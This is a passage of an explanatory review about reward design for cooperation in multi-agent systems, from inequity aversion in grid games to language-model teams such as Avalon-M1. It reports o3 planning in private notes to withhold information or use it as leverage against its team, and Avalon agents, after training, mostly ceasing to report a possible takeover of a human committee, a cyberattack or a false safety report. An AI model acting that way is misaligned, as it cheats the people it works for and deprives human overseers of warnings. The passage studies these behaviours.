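Increasing altruism alone led to more cleaning. Increasing fairness alone hardly changed the amount of cleaning but made the agents share both the work and the apples more equally. When agents gave almost no weight to their own returns, equality collapsed, presumably because an agent that values only its partner's apples has no reason to avoid cleaning the whole time.

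In Harvest, where agents need to limit how much they harvest rather than do unpaid work, equality was high under every objective and the fairness setting made little difference. Concern for the worse off is most useful when a task creates roles with very different rewards.

### Penalties for being ahead or behind

Hughes and colleagues took a different approach, called inequity aversion, from a 1999 economic model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. An agent loses reward both when others have more than it does and when it has more than others:

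own reward − a × (average shortfall) − b × (average lead)

The shortfall is how far the agent is behind agents that have more, and the lead is how far it is ahead of those that have less. Both are averaged over all the other agents. Because agents rarely eat at the same moment, the formula compares running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

The penalties that worked best were 5 for being behind and 0.05 for being ahead. Suppose one of five agents has a running total of 4 and the others have 0. The leader's average lead is 4, so it loses 0.2 in that step. Each of the others is behind one agent by 4 and level with three, so its average shortfall is 1 and it loses 5.

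In Cleanup, only the penalty for being ahead helped. In groups of five agents that all had this penalty, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more than selfish agents. An agent with plenty of apples can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning helps apples grow for the others. The penalty for being behind encourages agents to fine those who are ahead, but fines do not make cleaning more rewarding.

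In Harvest, by contrast, a single agent with a penalty for being behind could protect the apples by fining agents that took too many, although the group lost much of its reward to fines. In both games, the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties. The penalties seem to work mainly as an early warning, since they arrive long before the shortage that selfish behaviour causes.

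The penalty for being ahead works only if most of the group has it, because agents without it can free-ride on the work of those with it. Inequity aversion was also much less effective than altruism and fairness in Wei and colleagues' harder version of Cleanup. Inequity-averse pairs averaged about 140, with 42 for the worse-off agent, and results varied widely between runs. According to Wei and colleagues, the free rider mostly left some apples for the cleaner instead of helping to clean.

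### When the agents are not alike

Inequity aversion treats a difference in reward as a sign that somebody is behaving selfishly. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, point out that this fails when agents differ in ability or opportunity. They give the example of two prisoners who can each cooperate or defect. The first faces between 0 and 3 years in prison. The second faces between 5 and 8, because a previous conviction adds 5 years to every outcome. If the second prisoner exploits the first, the second serves 5 years and the first serves 3, so comparing their sentences would make the exploiter look like the victim.

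The researchers tested how this affects learning agents in two games, neither of them Cleanup. One was a version of Harvest with ten agents, in which an apple was worth 1.5 to five of them and 0.5 to the other five. For all ten to earn equal rewards, the second five would have to eat three times as many apples as the first five. Agents could also zap each other, which removed the target for 25 steps.

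Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. A related method, social value orientation, penalises an agent when the ratio between its own reward and the others' average departs from a target, here equality. With this method, both types zapped other agents about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward agents, because removing them narrowed the gap in rewards.

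Their correction has three parts:

- Each agent's running total is rescaled to its own range, from 0 for its lowest value so far to 1 for its highest. The two prisoners then have identical payoffs.
- Agents with more influence on the game get larger penalties. In Harvest, the multiplier for inequity aversion was 6 for high-reward agents and 4 for low-reward agents.
- Each agent compares itself with estimates of how all the others are doing. It updates these directly for agents it can see, and for the rest it takes the most recent estimates that visible agents pass on. No agent needs constant access to everybody's rewards.

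With these changes, both types of agent in Harvest cooperated more, and the high-reward agents no longer spent more time out of the game. In the second game, Coins, each of two agents could harm the other by taking its coins. When the coins were worth 1.5 to one agent and 0.5 to the other, selfish agents took every coin they could and averaged returns of about zero. Agents with the corrected inequity aversion learned to collect only their own coins.

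The results are averages over ten training runs per condition, but they do not show which of the three changes mattered. The comparison may also favour the new method. According to the appendix of *Fairness over Equality*, the researchers checked the original methods' settings in games with identical agents, but chose the new multipliers to suit the differences between agents.

Rescaling also changes who counts as worse off. An agent that has never earned more than 1 gets a rescaled score of 1 whenever it earns that much, even if the other agents earn 10. This makes sense if the agent can't do any better or if the units are arbitrary, but less so if the reward is food, because the agent may be doing as well as it ever has and still be starving. The sum of logarithms avoids the problem of units without using each agent's history to rescale its returns, because it ranks policies in the same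 order as the product of the returns.

### Levelling down

A penalty on inequality can fall because the worse off gain or because the better off lose. Philosophers call the second case levelling down. Hughes and colleagues deliberately produced it in a game called Take Apples. Two agents collected apples in separate rooms, and the agent on the left started with twice as many. The agent on the right could press a button that destroyed whatever the other had not yet collected. Pressing it brought no apples, and selfish agents did not press it, but agents with a penalty for being behind did.

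Suppose the rooms hold 20 and 10 apples, and the agent on the right presses the button when the other has collected 10. If the penalty for being behind is 5 and applies to the final amounts, the two outcomes compare as follows:

| Measure | Button not pressed: 20 and 10 | Button pressed: 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 30 | 20 |
| Minimum | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of logarithms | 5.30 | 4.61 |
| Gini index | 0.17 | 0 |
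| Right agent's reward after the penalty | −40 | 10 |

Destroying the apples leaves the minimum reward unchanged, because the weakest agent still has 10. An agent that learned to press the button by accident would therefore have no reason to stop. The sum of logarithms rises with every agent's return, so destroying the apples lowers it, which gives the agents a reason not to press the button.

Harming the strong can still raise a minimum reward if it helps the weak. In Harvest, zapping the most successful agent leaves more apples for the others, which may raise the lowest score. But if the others waste the apples and the weakest agent gains nothing, zapping doesn't raise the reward, whereas a penalty on inequality would fall as soon as the most successful agent stopped eating.

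### Diminishing rewards for the successful

An earlier method restrains strong agents without comparing them with other agents. In *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018) reduced an agent's reward if it had recently collected a lot. Each agent counted its own rewards over the last few steps. In the version they recommend, an agent received the full reward for an apple while its count was at or below a limit, and no reward once the count exceeded the limit. A smoother version multiplied the reward by e^(−count/τ), so with τ set to 2, an apple was worth 0.37 to an agent that had just eaten two.

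All agents followed the same rule, but weak agents seldom reached the limit. Sun and colleagues tested this rule in two games, one in which agents gathered apples on a five-by-five grid and one in which hunters chased prey. The stronger agent could move twice as fast as the weaker one. With diminishing rewards, the weaker agent obtained considerably more. The stronger agent usually still obtained more than the weaker one, as the researchers intended, because they did not want equal shares regardless of ability.

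The total tended to fall, because new apples and prey appeared only after an agent had taken the old ones. An apple that the strong agent leaves helps the weak agent only if the weak agent reaches it. The rule would also help little in Cleanup, because a harvester that had eaten enough would have less reason to eat but no new reason to clean.

When apples grew back slowly, the rule hardly changed how the agents shared them. The strong agent seldom ate enough in a short time to reach the limit, so it kept taking most of the apples. Sun and colleagues consider this a strength of the design, because agents hold back only when there is plenty. But it also means that the weakest member loses its protection when food is short.

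## Language-model teams trained on a shared reward

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest learned all their behavior from reward, so reward is enough to explain any help they gave. Language models are better subjects for testing whether agents rewarded for the group's success come to value the group, because they already know about cooperation from human text, and researchers can read their reasoning and place them in situations that their training did not cover. Help that raises an agent's own reward is not evidence that the agent values the group, so researchers need to test cases where helping no longer raises that reward.

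### Helping when it costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested eight models from 2025 without training them further. Ten agents running on the same model played for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who held each piece. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked, and they kept a copy of whatever they sent. An agent earned $10,000 for each task it completed and nothing for sending information, but every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

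The best plan is to request everything one lacks, send everything others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A simple program that followed this plan completed 204 tasks. To find out why the models fell short, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In a separate test, they paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared truthfully. The results for five of the models, as percentages of the program's 204 tasks, were as follows (the last column is calculated from the reported changes):

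| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Sharing automated | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 62% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 80% |

When sharing was automated, o3 came close to the best result, so it could request information and submit tasks. It did badly when it had to decide whether to answer requests. 39% of its private notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, although it gained nothing by withholding. The notes of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro contained no such plans.

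The evidence that o3-mini fails to cooperate is weaker. It answered 95% of requests when the agents made the requests themselves, but completed far fewer tasks when requests were automatic. Automation may have produced more requests than o3-mini could handle in a turn, which would be a failure of competence rather than cooperation.

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but this does not prove that o3 had been selfish. Bonuses added to the group's revenue, so an agent that followed the instructions had an extra reason to share. They also gave agents a clue about what to do. Without any bonus, spelling out the best plan raised o3's output by 83% and GPT-5-mini's by 99%, a larger gain than GPT-5-mini got from the bonus.

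Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro behaved almost the same after Yadav and colleagues introduced the bonus. Both models were already helping without it, but their instructions had told them to help, so they may have been following instructions without valuing the group.

### One lead, eight specialists and one reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a team reward. The model has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. A lead agent, called the CEO, receives a task, then chooses and hires up to eight specialists. The agents talk through a message board and private messages, share files, and can read one another's full records, including their reasoning.

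All the agents run on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A tester differs from an engineer only in its instructions and in what it has read and done since receiving them. In this respect the teams resemble the clonal groups in the foraging study.

Training covered 147 environments, including software projects, betting markets and scientific problems. Each round of training worked as follows:

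1. Sixteen teams attempt the same task separately.
2. For each team, the algorithm adds up all the rewards that all its agents earned before the time limit.
3. It compares each team's total with the average of the sixteen.
4. If a team did better than average, the algorithm makes everything its agents wrote more likely. If it did worse, the algorithm makes all of it less likely.

Suppose the average is 50 points and one team earns 60. A specialist that wasted the whole session gets the same credit as the teammate that solved the problem. Zarov and colleagues relied on large batches rather than estimates of individual contributions. They started with 200 groups of attempts per update and increased this to as many as 900, so that useless habits would appear about as often in bad teams as in good ones.

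The team's reward in *Avalon-M1* is a total rather than a minimum, so an agent has reason to help a struggling teammate only when helping adds more to the total than its own work would. *Avalon-M1* therefore provides evidence about shared reward in general, but little about rewards that favour the weakest member.

Two other features of the training pushed the agents towards teamwork. Teams lost reward if they hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, and the time limit favoured working in parallel. The limit rose from two hours to just over five hours during training.

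### What the team gained over a single agent

After 200 training steps, the researchers compared teams of up to eight specialists with the same model working alone. They also tested a single agent that had to write as much text as the whole team, and eight separate agents whose best answer another copy of the model selected. The scores on five of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | One agent | Team | One agent, same amount of text | Eight separate agents |
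|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Searching for facts (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

The team beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and averaged 3.6 percentage points higher across all 16. Much of the gain came from the extra text, since a single agent that wrote as much as the team achieved about four fifths of the improvement on the benchmarks where the team did better. The team's clearer advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as that agent and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents.

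Another model built on the same base, Nemotron 3 Super, did worse as a team than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks when it used the same tools. So Avalon's training seems to have taught it to work in a team, or at least to use these particular tools. Zarov and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same environments, so they cannot say how much of Avalon's improvement came from the team reward.

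### More offers of help

Early in training, a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in 10% of the runs that had at least two specialists. Near the end, this happened in almost 60% of them. The offers also became more specific. In a task about betting on American football, for example, a specialist noticed that the shared folder contained no prediction model, asked the teammate responsible for it how the work was going and offered to help.

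Longer runs explain some of the increase, because they give agents more time to make at least one offer. If agents had kept making offers at the original rate, lengthening the runs from two hours to five would have raised the share from 10% to about 23%. The rest of the increase suggests a real change in behaviour, though the figure counts plans and offers, not help that a teammate received and used.

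The reward alone can explain this change, since an agent that has finished its own work can still raise the total reward by helping another agent. More cooperation also doesn't necessarily lead to better results. In Malenfant's experiments on moral hazard, optimising for the group's welfare could increase cooperative acts without steadily increasing team success or welfare.

### Games outside the training

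Zarov and colleagues then tested the model in games that were not part of its training. They used versions saved at different points, the first after 50 of the 200 training steps, so the results do not show how the model behaved before any training on the team reward.

In a public goods game, each player decides how many of its points to put into a common pot, which grows and is then divided equally. If the pot grows by 60% in a two-player game, a player who puts in one point gets back only 0.8, but the pair gains 0.6. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping its own points.

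The Avalon agents contributed 49% of their endowment at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and 51% at step 200. Agents at every stage contributed generously at first, but from step 150 onwards nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

People behave similarly. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that their contributions in experiments usually start fairly high and decline over repeated rounds, and that researchers have studied costly punishment as one remedy. The late Avalon agents also became less generous within a game as fewer rounds remained in which others could return the generosity.

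Hunting the stag succeeded only if at least six of the eight agents chose it, while an agent that chose the hare was sure of 4 tokens. Over training, the share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of rounds in which groups coordinated fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three. If each agent had independently chosen the stag 56% of the time, at least six would have done so in about 24% of rounds, or 0.7 out of three. The agents' choices were therefore correlated, probably because some groups kept hunting the stag while others gave up after a failure.

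A fall in stag hunting is poor evidence that the agents cared less about the group. If a failed stag hunter gets nothing, as in the usual version of the game, an agent that cared only about the group's total would also choose the hare when it expected too few others to hunt the stag. The agents' reasoning fits this explanation. By step 150, nearly all of them mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, and they did not talk about their own interests more than before.

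The public goods game is a better test of values, since a contribution helps the group whatever the others do. An agent that valued the group's total would contribute even in the last round. Most of the late Avalon agents did not, so the team training had not taught them to care about whatever group they were in.

Two other games gave mixed results. In one, agents from two rival teams could spend tokens to harm the other team, keep them, give them to their own team or put them into a pool that benefited everyone. The share spent on harm fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to 10–12%. The agents kept much of what they saved and gave more to their own team, but never put more than 1% into the common pool.

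In the other game, eight crew members shared a limited supply of air, and two had to leave and die so that the other six could survive. In all 270 runs up to step 190, enough agents left in time. At step 200, the whole crew died in 2 of 30 runs. Most of the agents chosen by lot refused to leave, and nobody volunteered in their place.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation became more conditional. It held up when it was enforced or brought a benefit within the game, and declined when it depended on trust. The results for enforcement are clear, but trust and concern for the group are harder to separate. An agent may withhold a contribution because it expects others to withhold theirs, or because it has no reason to contribute once contributing no longer benefits it.

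### Reporting problems to humans

The researchers also tested three situations in which agents could do something harmful, refuse, or report the problem to someone outside the team.

| Situation | Harmful act | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can take control from a human committee | No agent did so | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Other agents urge them to join a cyberattack | No agent did so | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, and 3% or less from step 150 |
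| Engineers face pressure to sign a false safety report | At least 99% refused | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190 and 53% at step 200 |

Agents kept refusing to cause harm, but in two of the three situations they almost stopped reporting it, even though they had usually noticed the problem. In the cyberattack, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, and in 70% at step 200.

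Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. The time limit may have contributed, since an agent that stops to write to an outsider has less time for work that earns points. Loyalty to the team seems a less likely explanation, because in the public goods game the late agents gave their own group less than they had at step 100.

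A team reward counts only the results that the designer includes. Here, the team's score doesn't include what happens to the people at risk from an unsafe product. If agents learn to help whoever affects their reward, they could help their teammates more while showing less concern for people outside the team. Rewarding the team for its weakest member's success would leave the same gap, because it protects only that member.

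### Habit, value or shared weights

At least three explanations fit the increase in offers of help. The model may have learned a habit of offering help because teams whose members offered help scored well. It may have come to value its teammates' success. Or the agents may have cooperated because they were copies of one model.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards agents directly for individual statements and requests that pass on information. Models trained this way did better on average in all seven collaboration tasks that they had not seen before, and the results favoured this direct reward over a reward for the team's outcome alone. The agents learned to communicate usefully because each useful message was rewarded. Neither the transfer of this skill to new tasks nor the offers of help in Avalon show that agents valued their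 teammates.

Agents that share weights could cooperate even if they have no habit of cooperating and no concern for others. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice can compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, which are worth 3 and 1 in Garrido-Merchán's prisoner's dilemma. If the other player copies the agent's choice with probability b and defects otherwise, cooperating is worth 3b on average and defecting is worth 1, so a selfish agent should cooperate once b exceeds one third.

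Many language models reason in this way. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, six of them always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reasoned mostly about their own payoff. At high similarity, they often argued that players who think alike will choose alike, but rarely mentioned both players' welfare.

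Similarity had much less effect with more than two players. One reason is that if each of seven companions has an independent 90% chance of making the same choice, all seven do so only 48% of the time. Eight-player Avalon games are therefore a hard setting for this kind of cooperation.

Telling language models that they are playing against themselves can make them cooperate more or less, depending on their other instructions. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told four models this in a public goods game, when each was in fact playing another model. With instructions to put the common good first, the models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points fewer out of 10 than when they were told only that they faced another AI. With instructions to be selfish, they contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more. Rewording the prompts made most of these differences much smaller.

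Shared weights alone cannot explain why Avalon's behaviour changed, since the agents shared weights from the start. But training may have changed how they responded to similar teammates. Training also made help more reliable, because any update that made one specialist more helpful did the same for the others.

Researchers could use mixed teams to distinguish between the explanations. If an Avalon agent helped other copies of Avalon but not an equally capable agent running on a different model, similarity would be the likely cause. Researchers could also vary whether help was useful. An agent that helped only out of habit would keep offering help to teammates who did not need it, while one that valued their success would help when it mattered, even at some loss to itself. Training the same model on individual reward would show whether the team reward caused the helping at all.

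### Paying for the best member

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, did include a version with individual reward. They trained teams of four small language models, all copies of one another, with no leader and no assigned roles. Each agent worked on its own copy of the problem and could send messages to the others. The team's reward was

reward = best result × (1 − 0.25 × share of the text allowance used)

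A team receives at most 1 for success and at most 0 for failure. If it succeeds using half its allowance, it receives 0.875. Every agent gets the same credit.

A small example illustrates their objection to rewarding a team for its average score. If one of four agents finds the answer, the average is only 0.25. The other three can raise it to 1 by solving the problem again or by letting the first agent persuade them, but neither helps a user who needs one correct answer. If the reward is based on the team's best result, the team already scores 1 before the penalty for text, so further messages only reduce its reward.

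Rewarding a team for its best member's result can still make every member's contribution necessary. In one task, each agent held a private number, and at least one agent had to submit the complete list in order. Teams with the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each agent was rewarded only for its own list.

The agents in the second version learned to wait for their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent them at all. An agent's number was useful only to the others, so sending it earned the agent nothing. This is close to the situation in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, but here the agents learned to withhold their numbers through training on individual reward. The shared reward removed the conflict, because an agent gained whenever any teammate completed the list.

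In a second task, agents searched a maze for an exit, and the two kinds of reward worked about equally well. Each agent could reach the exit alone, but reports from teammates helped. The agents did not need a shared reward to exchange information, since they all benefited from the exchange.

These comparisons show the effect of reward on helping more clearly than Avalon's training does, though Jha and colleagues trained only one team policy per condition. The same small model learned to share its number when sharing increased its reward and to withhold it when sharing did not, so its sharing is not evidence that it values helping. Jha and colleagues did not test whether the agents trained on shared reward would keep sharing after the reward changed.

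The number-sharing task gets harder as the team grows because errors compound, as they did in Malenfant's larger teams. Teams with the shared reward outperformed the other versions with up to twelve agents, but all versions struggled with sixteen. One missing message can ruin the result even when the reward depends on the best member, much as one missing piece of information held up a task in Yadav and colleagues' experiment.

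### Choosing between the best, the total and the weakest

The three measures can rank the same results differently. Suppose three agents each handle a different customer's request, and a grader scores the results from 0 to 10:

| Results | Best | Total | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9 and 0 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| 6, 6 and 5 | 6 | 17 | 5 |

The best result and the total both favour the first row, in which one customer gets nothing. If each customer matters, a better measure is the weakest result, or a softer alternative such as the sum of logarithms, with a small constant added to each result to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Designers also have most reason to worry about training a team on its total in this kind of task, because the team can increase that total by neglecting the hardest request.

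If the three agents are instead trying to prove the same theorem, the customer needs only one correct proof, so the best result is the right measure. Failed attempts use time and computing power but do no other harm. The total is the right measure when separate results add up, such as bugs found in different parts of a program or money earned in different markets, and it doesn't matter which agent produces them.

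A team often produces a single result, such as a program that passes 80% of its tests. If every agent's score is that result, the best, average and weakest scores are all 80%, so rewarding the weakest is the same as rewarding the average or the best. The scores differ only if the designer scores each agent separately, which can be misleading when agents have different jobs. In Avalon's software teams, a lead engineer often did most of the building while others tested and reviewed the work. If each agent were scored on the code it wrote, rewarding the lowest score would encourage testers to write unnecessary code.

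A designer who wants to protect the weakest should therefore score the people or parts that the work is for, not necessarily the agents doing it. For a program with three essential components, the reward could be the quality of the worst component, however many agents worked on it. A specialist that had finished its own part would then gain by helping with the worst one. Neither *Avalon-M1* nor *s³* tested such a reward, so it is an open question whether language-model teams would learn to give this help or get stuck because most of their work leaves the reward unchanged.
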